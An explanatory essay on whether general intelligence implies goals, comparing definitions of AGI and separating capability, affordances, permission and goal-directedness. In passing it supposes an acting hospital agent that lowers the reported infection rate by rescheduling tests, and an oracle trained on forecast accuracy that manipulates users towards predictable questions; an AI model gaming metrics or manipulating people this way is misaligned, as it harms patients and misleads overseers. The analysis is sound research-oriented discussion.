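# Does general intelligence imply goals? What a definition of AGI settles, and how a pure reasoner differs from an agent

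## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build one, and part of the argument over whether they should turns on what such a system would want. People often try to answer that from the meaning of the term. An AGI is intelligent by definition, so it must have aims, as other intelligent beings do, and if its aims differ from ours we are in trouble. Written out in steps, the reasoning runs:

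1. The system is an AGI.
2. So it can reason well about anything.
3. So it has goals.
4. So it is dangerous unless its goals are good.

The argument from AGI to danger has three steps, and each needs its own support. The step from AGI to good reasoning depends partly on what "AGI" means, and it is the most a definition could establish. The step from good reasoning to goals depends on how reasoning systems work, and the step from goals to danger depends on what a system with goals is in a position to do.

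### What a definition can settle

Some claims are true by definition and others are about the world, and hospital statistics show how easily people confuse the two. In 2015 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks infections that patients catch in hospital, changed its definition of a urinary infection caused by a catheter. A urine sample now had to contain more bacteria, and yeasts and moulds no longer counted. Reportable cases fell by more than 40% as a result, according to *Diagnostic stewardship to improve patient outcomes and healthcare-associated infection (HAI) metrics* (Singh, Claeys and colleagues, 2024), although the new definition did not cure any patients. It is now true by definition that a sample containing only yeast is not a reportable catheter infection, but whether the patient is ill is still a claim about the world.

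Definitions of "AGI" also differ in whether they require autonomy. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, uses the term for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A machine that only answered questions, however well, could meet DeepMind's definition but would not meet OpenAI's.

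If a definition of AGI includes goals, "An AGI has goals" is true by definition and step 3 seems safe, but the difficulty moves to step 1. Nobody can then call a system an AGI without first examining it to check that it has goals. The usual definitions also give less support than they seem to for the step from AGI to good reasoning, since median performance on most tasks falls well short of reasoning well about every subject.

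### Two systems in a hospital

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system how to cut infections, and the system returns a ranked list of measures with their predicted effects and does nothing else. The measures could come from *Current Approaches on Nurse-Performed Interventions to Prevent Healthcare-Acquired Infections*, a review of 22 articles that covers oral hygiene and a half-upright position for patients on ventilators, limits on how long a urinary catheter stays in, and taurolidine lock solutions for lines into the bloodstream. The predicted effects might draw on an estimate by Umscheid and colleagues, cited in *Bundle care approach to reduce device associated infections in post-living-donor-liver transplantation*, that hospitals could prevent 65–70% of infections from central lines and urinary catheters and 55% of pneumonia cases linked to ventilators.

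Another hospital tells its system to reduce infections and gives it access to email, purchasing and staff scheduling. This system writes to the ward managers, orders the lock solution and assigns a nurse to the morning round to check catheters. A month later it reviews the infection figures and tries something else on the wards where they have not changed.

The advisory system and the acting system may contain the same knowledge, and could even be two copies of one model. The acting system need not be the better planner. To estimate accurately the effect of "check every catheter daily", the advisory system must work out who would do the checking, what they would stop doing, and how soon the infection count would respond. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats planning as a special kind of reasoning that aims to predict which sequence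 of actions will succeed best. On that view, a good ranked list already contains most of a plan. The difference is that the advisory system gives its plan to a reader, while the acting system enters its plan into the hospital's order book and rota.

That difference matters most when the most effective way to change a number is a bad idea. Official US infection figures rest largely on laboratory tests. *A business case for diagnostic stewardship* reports that the federal health insurance programmes cut payments by 1% to hospitals ranked in the worst quarter nationally, which costs a typical 200-bed community hospital an estimated $200,000 to $600,000 a year. A hospital can therefore improve its ranking by testing less. Singh and colleagues describe ways to do it, such as taking a urine culture only once the catheter has been out for 48 hours, so that nobody attributes the infection to the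 catheter, or waiting until antibiotics have made a negative result likely. Both methods lower the count and can harm the patient. Some hospitals did respond to the penalties by testing less, though how often this happens is hard to establish.

Both AI systems could have all of this information. If someone asks the advisory system what would lower the *reported* rate, "take fewer cultures" is a correct answer, and an infection-control nurse can read it and reject it. The acting system, if its instruction amounts to lowering the reported rate, can reach the same conclusion and reschedule the tests, and its managers may see only that the rate is falling.

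*Comparative Evaluation and Performance of Large Language Models in Clinical Infection Control* (Wong, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of something close to the advisory arrangement at Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong. Three language models worked through 30 cases drawn from the records of infection-control nurses. Each model asked clarifying questions, received answers from staff and then wrote recommendations, which sixteen nurses and doctors rated. The scores were positive on the whole, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 gave useful advice overall. But a separate review of the written advice found that DeepSeek V3 had recommended tuberculosis treatment on a positive smear alone, without considering related bacteria that can produce the same result. Wong and colleagues judged the models unfit for autonomous use. All three models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well avoid that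 mistake. It did no harm in the study because the models could only write, but a system able to order drugs could have started a patient on the wrong treatment.

### Capabilities, affordances and goals

A *capability* is something a system can do when given a task, whether or not it would do it unasked. Both hospital systems have the capability to plan an infection campaign. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. The acting system can send email, spend money and change the rota, while the advisory system can only write text to whoever asked. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between intelligence and affordances with a person who has locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world.

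The four-step argument omits affordances, a system's means of acting, and this leaves a gap in its last step. Bengio and colleagues hold that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness together to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one of them would remove most of the risk of losing control. If they are right, a system with bad goals but no means of acting is not dangerous in the way step 4 claims. They caution, however, that even a system confined to an isolated computer has some affordances if it can talk to its operators.

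A *goal* is an outcome that a system steers towards in preference to others. More exact definitions conflict with one another, but the examples from Bengio and colleagues are enough to start with. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to assign accurate probabilities, such as the probability that a wound is infected, has no goal. By the same account, it would have a preference if its makers artificially gave one verdict twice the weight of the other.

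### Agents, oracles and pure reasoners

An *agent* chooses its actions because of the outcomes it expects them to bring about. The acting system is an agent in this sense, since it moves the nurse to the morning round because it expects fewer infections to follow. Many computer scientists use the word more widely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, which covers anything that perceives its environment and acts in it. Genewein and colleagues also call a question-answering language model an agent when it interacts with a lasting world, even though its only actions are text. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about the advisory system but disagree about whether it is an agent, because one uses the wide sense and the other the narrow. The narrow sense is the useful one for the four-step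 argument, because the wide sense covers nearly every AI system and so doesn't help anyone work out which ones to worry about.

An *oracle* is an AI system confined to answering questions. A *pure reasoner* is a system that maps questions to answers and whose training selects answers for being correct, not for their effects on the world. An oracle is not necessarily a pure reasoner, because restricting a system to answering questions doesn't determine why it gives one answer rather than another.

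A system can be an oracle without being a pure reasoner. Suppose the makers of the advisory system reward it whenever next quarter's infection figures match its forecast. It would still be an oracle, because it only answers questions. But the hospital acts on its list, so the list affects the figures. Training of this kind would favour recommending measures whose results are easy to forecast, even where less predictable ones would spare more patients. Genewein and colleagues raise the general problem that an oracle whose only goal is to minimise future prediction error has an implicit incentive to make the world more predictable, and to manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers. Leaving humans to take the actions, as with what some writers call "tool AI", does not by itself remove that incentive.

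### Planning, goals and permission

Step 3 is also unclear because people who say a system "has goals" may mean that it can plan, that it has a goal of its own, or that someone lets it act without approval. A hospital could encounter a system that fits any one of these descriptions but not the others.

The advisory system can plan, and its answer might be a twelve-month programme with fallback measures for each ward. If it is a pure reasoner, it does not produce the programme to pursue a goal of its own, and it is permitted only to reply.

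A program can have a goal without planning. An example would be a small program on the ward computer that decides, for each patient with a catheter, whether to suggest removing it. Its makers trained it by trial and error, with fewer infections in the log as the only reward. It doesn't look beyond the current suggestion, and it cannot act alone because a nurse must confirm each one. But the goal of a low count is part of the program rather than something a user types in, so typing something else won't remove it.

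It is less clear whether the acting system has a goal of its own, because its aim came from the hospital's instruction. If deleting the instruction ends the steering, the system was pursuing the hospital's goal and may have had none of its own. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about language models. By their definition, a model that has only learned to model human text is not goal-directed, but a user can write a goal into its input and, with suitable software, use it in a goal-directed way.

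Systems that have no goals and cannot plan are often allowed to act without approval. For example, a script that reorders hand gel whenever the stock falls below 200 bottles may run all night without anyone's approval. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can only call a calculator, yet works through many sums in the background without supervision. They define *autonomy* as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Their scale runs through five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

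Companies have practical reasons to separate what an AI system can do from what it is allowed to do. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework written by ExxonMobil staff, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare an AI system to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to ask first. They grade the system's capability on one scale and the organisation's permission on another. The permitted level cannot exceed the system's capability, and how far below it the system operates depends on the risk, whether people can reverse its actions, and who will answer for the result. In their trial of the framework, they held a data engineering agent below the level its abilities would have allowed.

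The hospital could do the same with the acting system. It could require a manager's signature on every order and rota change, without changing the model, or it could set a target and a budget and let the system work on its own. Zheng and colleagues warn that at that level, failures come more often from how people specified the task than from mistakes in carrying it out. Telling the system to "get infections down" and measuring success by the reported count is a specification error.

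Researchers do not always distinguish ability from permission. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark is evidence that the system can do the work. It does not show whether the hospital allows the system to act alone, and a different test would be needed to show whether the system has a goal of its own.

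## What the main definitions of AGI require

Suppose the makers of the advisory hospital system expand it until it answers questions on any subject as well as a capable person does. It can explain a contract, find the mistake in a proof and plan a building project, but it still only answers questions. Whether it is an AGI depends on the definition.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term AGI to a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud, and credits Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel with popularising it among computer scientists in 2001. Legg and Marcus Hutter later set out a mathematical measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). OpenAI put its own definition of AGI into its charter in 2018. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on the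 tests that psychologists give to people, while *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) takes the working scientist as its model.

| Definition | What it requires | Would a system that only answers questions qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Rivals or surpasses the human brain, reasons with general knowledge, and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" | Unclear. It depends on whether giving advice counts as being usable in an operation |
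| Legg and Hutter, 2007 (intelligence in general) | "An agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" | It gets a score, with its answers counted as actions. There is no pass mark |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | No |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | For "Competent AGI", at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Yes, if it can also learn new skills |
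| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | The "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", across ten abilities | Almost. A few test items need more than an answer |
| Bennett, 2025 | Adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, which takes autonomy, agency and motives | No |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Median human level on most cognitive tasks | Yes |

Of these definitions, only Bennett's requires motives, so only Bennett's could make step 3 of the four-step argument true by definition. OpenAI's requires autonomy, but a system could work unaided for a week on an assigned task and still have no goal beyond that task.

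### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter set out to define intelligence for any machine at all. They collected definitions from psychologists and noticed that most described an individual succeeding at something in surroundings it did not fully know beforehand. They condensed these into the sentence quoted in the table and then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

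The symbols mean the following.

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each observation and reward that could come next. A reward is a number from 0 to 1.
- V(π, μ) is the value, meaning the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
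- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment carries in the sum. Each extra bit of description halves it, so simple environments count most.
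- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

To illustrate the sum with invented numbers, suppose E contains just two environments, each with a left and a right button. The correct button is the left one in environment A and the right one in environment B. Pressing it in round k gives a reward of 2^(−k), so the available reward is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and 1 in total. A takes 3 bits to describe and B takes 4, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/16.

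| Agent | Value in A | Value in B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1 | 0 | 1/8 + 0 = 0.125 |
| Presses at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/16 + 1/32 ≈ 0.094 |
| Presses left once, then keeps to whichever button pays | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 + 1/32 ≈ 0.156 |

The agent that learns which button gives a reward scores highest. In B it misses the half of the reward offered in the first round, because it can't yet know that it is in B, but it collects all the rest. The agent that always presses left behaves as if it had a goal of its own, and so it earns nothing in B.

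The test supplies the reward, and a high score shows skill at pursuing whatever goal that reward defines. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent but decided against it because that would limit each agent to one goal. They used a separate reward signal instead, so that the environment defines what counts as success.

An agent can score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure without wanting reward. They write that the agent's goal is to maximise reward, and that in a narrow sense this goal is fixed, but their formal definition puts no limits on how the agent works inside. They allow π to be a human pressing buttons on a keyboard. A person who did this for an hourly wage, with no interest in the reward, would get the same score as an enthusiast who pressed the same buttons. The score also doesn't measure what a system would do if the reward signal stopped meaning anything.

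Two of their examples show how an answering system would fare. In one, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The guess has no effect on the coins, so a system that simply gives the most likely answer ("one", if the coins are fair) plays perfectly. The other example is a playground slide. In each round the player can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down in the next round for a larger one. The rewards shrink as the game goes on. Resting forever earns 1/16 in total, while alternating between climbing and sliding earns about 1/3. A system that picks whichever answer brings the largest immediate reward will stay at the bottom. To do better, it has to choose moves for their later effects, or someone has to ask it which sequence of moves would earn the most and then carry out the answer. By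 definition, the measure scores agents, because it counts every output as an action and gives credit only for the reward that follows.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. Bennett's deeper objection is that the score depends on the choice of reference computer, and a suitable choice can make any software agent optimal. Legg and Hutter reply that switching computers changes K by no more than a constant, which should be small for any reasonable machine. But the weights fall exponentially as K increases, so even a modest constant matters. On a computer that describes A in 1 bit and B in 20, the agent that always presses left scores 0.5, and the agent that learns beats it by less than a millionth.

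Another critique, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor (prefer the simplest explanation that fits) to justify giving simpler environments more weight. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, avoid most of these problems by using the score only as a loose guide. They use it to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, and do not try to place AGI at a particular value.

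### Definitions that include autonomy

The widened advisory system does not meet the autonomy requirement in OpenAI's charter, however good its answers are, because it does nothing until someone asks. The charter does not specify how much autonomy is enough.

OpenAI has not always used this wording. An older web page, OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and a system that only answers questions could meet that description. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, but his statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), does not define AGI. It is unclear which definition the company now has in mind.

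Morris and colleagues also criticize the charter because some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear economic value. They also think that measuring AGI by economic value implies that someone must put a system to work before it counts as AGI, even though a legal or social obstacle might be all that prevents this.

Bennett's definition requires more than OpenAI's. Following the AGI researcher Pei Wang, he defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and he defines an AGI as an artificial scientist that can prioritise, plan and perform useful experiments. The widened advisory system could design an experiment but not run one, and it would never pick a research question unless asked.

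Bennett lists "motives" as a requirement without defining them, and elsewhere in the survey he favours treating a system's purpose as whatever the system does. If motives are only purposes in that sense, the script that reorders hand gel has them too, and knowing that an AGI has motives helps us very little in judging whether to fear it. If motives require more than that, the definition is more informative, but it is harder to show that any given machine meets it.

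### Definitions that leave autonomy out

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed six principles for a good one. Two are directly relevant to agency: a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and it should concern potential, so that a system can qualify before anyone deploys it. They rate systems on performance (how well they do tasks compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do). "Competent AGI" is the second of five levels above zero. The third and fourth require the 90th and 99th percentiles, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, and the fifth requires a system to outperform everyone.

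A separate scale covers autonomy, with the AI system's role rising from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. The widened advisory system would sit near the bottom of this scale but could still be a Competent AGI. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) interprets these roles as choices people make when deploying a system, which do not measure its capacity to direct itself. However, according to *Defining AI Agents*, Morris and colleagues expect greater autonomy to become possible as capabilities grow.

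"Levels of AGI" lists learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help as prerequisites for generality. The first could exclude some systems that only answer questions. For example, a system that forgets each conversation when it ends might not meet it. Giving that system goals would not help, because the failure would be one of memory and learning.

Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the Competent AGI of Morris and colleagues, but the two standards differ. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who already have the skill in question, so it must write English about as well as the median fluent writer. If the comparison were instead with the median human being, who does not speak Finnish, a system that could not translate Finnish at all would match that person at the task.

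Hendrycks and colleagues give the most detailed list. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results, and take ten abilities from it, each worth 10% of the total. Three concern memory: working memory, and the storage and the retrieval of long-term memories. Two concern the senses, visual and auditory processing. The other five are speed, mathematics, general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, and reading and writing.

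A system that scores 100% on the test is an AGI. Planning is one of five skills under on-the-spot reasoning, and is described as "devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal". The test question supplies the goal, so a system can get full marks for a plan without wanting to carry it out. The listed skills do not include motivation or acting without supervision.

A strict grader would still fail the widened advisory system, for reasons that have little to do with goals. The speed items include moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, quickly and accurately, which a system confined to text cannot do. Long-term memory storage includes remembering a person's corrections and applying them unprompted over time. In the terms used earlier, the pointer test checks for an affordance and the memory test for a capability. The pointer test fits awkwardly with the rest of the definition,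 because Hendrycks and colleagues say they aim to measure the mind and leave aside the quality of its "actuators or sensors".

Gubrud's definition predates this dispute and does not settle it. "Usable" suggests a tool that somebody operates, but some phases of a military operation need a person to act as well as advise. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, also credits him with the first use of the term but quotes him without the words "industrial or military". This omission makes the definition look broader and more peaceful than it does in Morris and colleagues' version.

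### Whether agency belongs in the definition

People who want agency in the definition can argue that intelligence shows only in successful action. Legg and Hutter allow that something might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having any objective, but they add that nobody could observe this intelligence and that it would make no practical difference. Several psychologists they quote agree, including David Wechsler, whose definition covers the ability to act purposefully and deal effectively with one's surroundings. Morris and colleagues describe a similar test proposed by the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman. An AI system gets $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million, so it could not pass just by listing excellent investments.

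Bennett argues that it makes no sense to call software intelligent by itself, because its success depends on the hardware that runs it and the environment in which someone judges the result. Changing either can turn success into failure, even if the software stays the same. He concludes that a definition of intelligence has to cover the whole system at work in its environment.

These arguments show that a tester needs the system to do something, but answering questions counts. An examiner can find out which of two students knows more chemistry without learning whether either of them cares about it. Bennett's point also applies to systems that answer questions, because their success depends on who asks and who reads the reply. It is a reason to describe the whole arrangement, but it does not show that the software needs motives. Legg and Hutter quote a statement by 52 experts that defines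 intelligence as the capability to reason, plan, solve problems, learn quickly and so on, with no mention of succeeding at anything. They respond that these abilities allow us to achieve our goals, and that they prefer to define intelligence by its effects. That is a reasonable choice of what to measure, but a system that nobody has given a goal could still have these abilities.

Feng and colleagues point out that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, which is one reason to leave agency out of a definition of AGI. They describe one example agent at each of their five levels of autonomy, with the same model and tools throughout. If the definition required autonomy, the same model could become an AGI or stop being one when somebody changed the approval settings.

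Including agency in the definition of AGI also obscures the empirical question of whether a particular system has motives. Suppose a company builds a question-answering system that designs drugs better than any laboratory. Under Bennett's definition it is not an AGI, so a law written for AGIs in his sense would not apply to it, whatever people could do with its answers. Someone who has learned from Bennett that AGIs have motives, and then hears the system called an AGI under Genewein and colleagues' definition, may conclude that it has motives although nobody has checked.

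It is better to judge the four-step argument using a definition of AGI that leaves out agency, because the dispute is over whether capable systems have goals. A definition that includes autonomy can be right for other work. An economist who wants to know when machines will replace office staff needs to know whether they can do the job unattended, so OpenAI's definition, which includes autonomy, suits that question better than a list of mental abilities.

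### Whether to use the term at all

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on psychological tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and there was not enough evidence to decide under economic definitions. He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve some caution, but the disagreement among the definitions is clear from their wording.

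He thinks more evidence about what systems can do will not end this disagreement, because people who define AGI differently disagree about what is worth measuring. The choice of definition also has financial and legal consequences, since some contracts and regulations take effect when AGI arrives. He proposes keeping the term but checking who wrote each definition, who gains from it, and who may certify that a system meets it or revise the threshold.

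In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop organising their work around the term. They say it creates an "illusion of consensus" about goals that people do not share. They also object to presenting a choice of values as a technical matter, citing Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example, and they see OpenAI's definition as a research goal set by commercial incentives. In their view, "generality" also lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for. They want the field to pursue many specific goals and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

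Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument is about how to direct research, and it doesn't show that "AGI" is useless in a discussion of risk. They credit Morris and colleagues, who use the term but state exactly what they mean by each level, with avoiding the illusion of consensus. But the advice to be specific also applies to the four-step argument. We could replace "The system is an AGI" with a statement of which tasks the system can do, how well, and compared with whom. We would then need a separate statement of what it can do without asking. Neither statement would mention goals unless someone had found evidence of them.

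## What a definition can and cannot show about capabilities

People often use the definition of AGI to support very specific claims about what such a system could do. They say that an AGI could run a vaccine trial, or break into a bank's computers, because an AGI is by definition able to do whatever a person can. Written out, with X for the task in question, the argument is:

1. An AGI can do whatever a person can do.
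2. A person can do X.
3. This system is an AGI.
4. So this system can do X.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. But under this definition, nobody can establish premise 3 without checking that the system can do everything a person can, including X. Anyone who doubts that the system could run a vaccine trial has the same reason to doubt that it is an AGI.

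Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Arguing "By Definition"* (2008) describes the general mistake of answering evidence with a definition. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because he has a human shape, and things with a human shape tend to have human biochemistry. The prediction would work just as well if dictionaries defined "human" differently. It becomes less certain if somebody has seen Socrates preparing an antidote, and a person who replies that humans are mortal by definition is ignoring that information. Yudkowsky thinks people mostly say "by definition" when someone has given them a reason for doubt, though he admits that he has no statistics.

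We can make the same kind of prediction about AI systems, up to a point. A model that passes exams in law, medicine and physics will probably pass one in history. If a person passed those exams, we could also predict that she will remember next week what her supervisor told her today, because people who have one of these abilities usually have the other. But a language model might pass all four exams and retain nothing from one conversation to the next.

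One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that arguments without definitions are worse, because nobody can catch a speaker who changes the meaning of a word halfway through. The reader advised holding people to exactly the definition they gave, which is a good way to treat premise 1.

### What follows when a system does meet a definition

"Whatever a person can do" could mean what a typical person can do or what somebody somewhere can do. Only the second includes removing a brain tumour. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot be the basis of a theoretical definition, because people differ too much to provide a fixed standard, there is no agreed list of tasks, and people are good mainly at the tasks their surroundings and culture have set them. Aguilera Briones adds that the person who claims human-level performance may also have chosen the tasks and the comparison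 group. He notes that this limits how much the test results show about generality, though it doesn't make them false.

The word "most" weakens the argument further. Genewein and colleagues ask for median human performance on most cognitive tasks, so if there were 100 tasks, a system that reached the median on 80 of them would meet their standard. But someone who knows only that the system meets the standard can't tell whether X is one of the 80 or one of the other 20, so under such a definition the argument is no longer valid for any particular task.

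Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring full marks on every ability they list, so an AGI in their sense has all of those abilities. But the list leaves out the specialist know-how that employers pay for, so we can't tell from their definition whether an AGI could perform brain surgery.

A definition can establish at most a minimum level of performance on the tasks it names, and it may not limit the cost. Genewein and colleagues consider a case in which the computing cost of a fixed job falls by a factor of four each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The system "can" do the job on both dates, but an ordinary hospital could afford it only on the later one. A test that counts only correct answers also doesn't limit the time taken to reach them. Hendrycks and colleagues do count speed, giving it a tenth of the marks.

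Reliability is harder to specify. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a familiar experience in which a language model answers one question correctly, then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. A model can be very good on average and still be hard to use, because its user can't tell which questions it will get wrong. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. A system with an independent 95% chance of getting each step right will average 95% on a test that scores steps separately, but it will complete a 20-step task without error only about 36% of the time.

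A definition that sets a minimum doesn't set a maximum, so a "human-level" system may be able to do more than a human. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. They also note that people can copy a program along with everything it has learned, and run it faster on better hardware. These are reasonable grounds for expecting an AGI to outdo people in some respects, but they come from facts about computers, not from the definition.

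### How an average hides gaps

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025, on the ten abilities, each worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
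| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 57% in total, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, so its total doesn't mean it is a little over halfway to human ability in everything. A score of 90% could be just as uneven, because a system could reach it with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth.

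The total is an ordinary average, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean is reduced more by low scores. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, each written as a fraction (0.9 for general knowledge, 1 for mathematics). One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so its geometric mean is also zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

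M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, and as p approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which depends even more on the weakest scores. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%.

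Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. The true value is zero, but he replaces any score of zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. He describes one millionth as too small to affect the scores, but using one thousandth instead would raise the geometric mean to about 31%. His overall figure is less sensitive to this choice, and would fall only to about 22% if the zero were kept.

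He argues that the stricter measure is better because human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory. He also notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on a hard set of visual puzzles, closer to the stricter measure's 24% than to the 58% he gets from an ordinary average. This comparison is weak evidence because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other.

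Which average is better depends on whether the user can work around a gap in the model's abilities. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 3 points out of 10, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54%. That second increase would be misleading for a hospital that wants single answers and can paste the relevant notes into each question. For a job that involves learning a ward's habits over several months, a memory storage score of zero could make the model unsuitable whatever its other scores. The choice of average doesn't affect which systems count as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because a system with full marks in every area scores 100% on all of them.

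These results are for 2025 models. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% does not show how the systems now in use would score.

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest reporting a model's whole profile instead of an average. They use "jaggedness" to mean a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that differs from that of humans. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. This puts the model's distance above or below the human average on the same scale for every task. They cap the result, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result cannot outweigh the rest.

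The worked example uses a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on the mathematics, better than about 97% of the human competitors, and −1.02 on the puzzles, worse than about 84% of people. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47. The spread of a model's scores gives a "jaggedness index", which fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two models because the puzzle score rose more than the mathematics score. With only two tasks, the example illustrates the method but can't establish whether Gemini became more even overall. The index also measures only evenness, so a model that was equally bad at everything would get the best possible score, 0.

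### Whether ability at one task predicts ability at another

Models' uneven performance across subjects doesn't settle whether reasoning ability is broad. If models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at law, coding and biology, then a good result in one subject is evidence about the others, however we define AGI.

Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones. He proposed a single underlying variable, g, for general intelligence. A common way to look for such a variable is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. With five tests, one sum would capture 100% of the variation if the scores were perfectly correlated and about 20% if they were unrelated.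 *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the figure is typically 40–60% in people.

Early studies of language models found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues reported three in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a single dominant factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Krakauer reports that they preferred to call it "achievement" because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

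Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half the scores were missing, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. One component accounted for 90% of the variation in these models' scores, far more than in people's.

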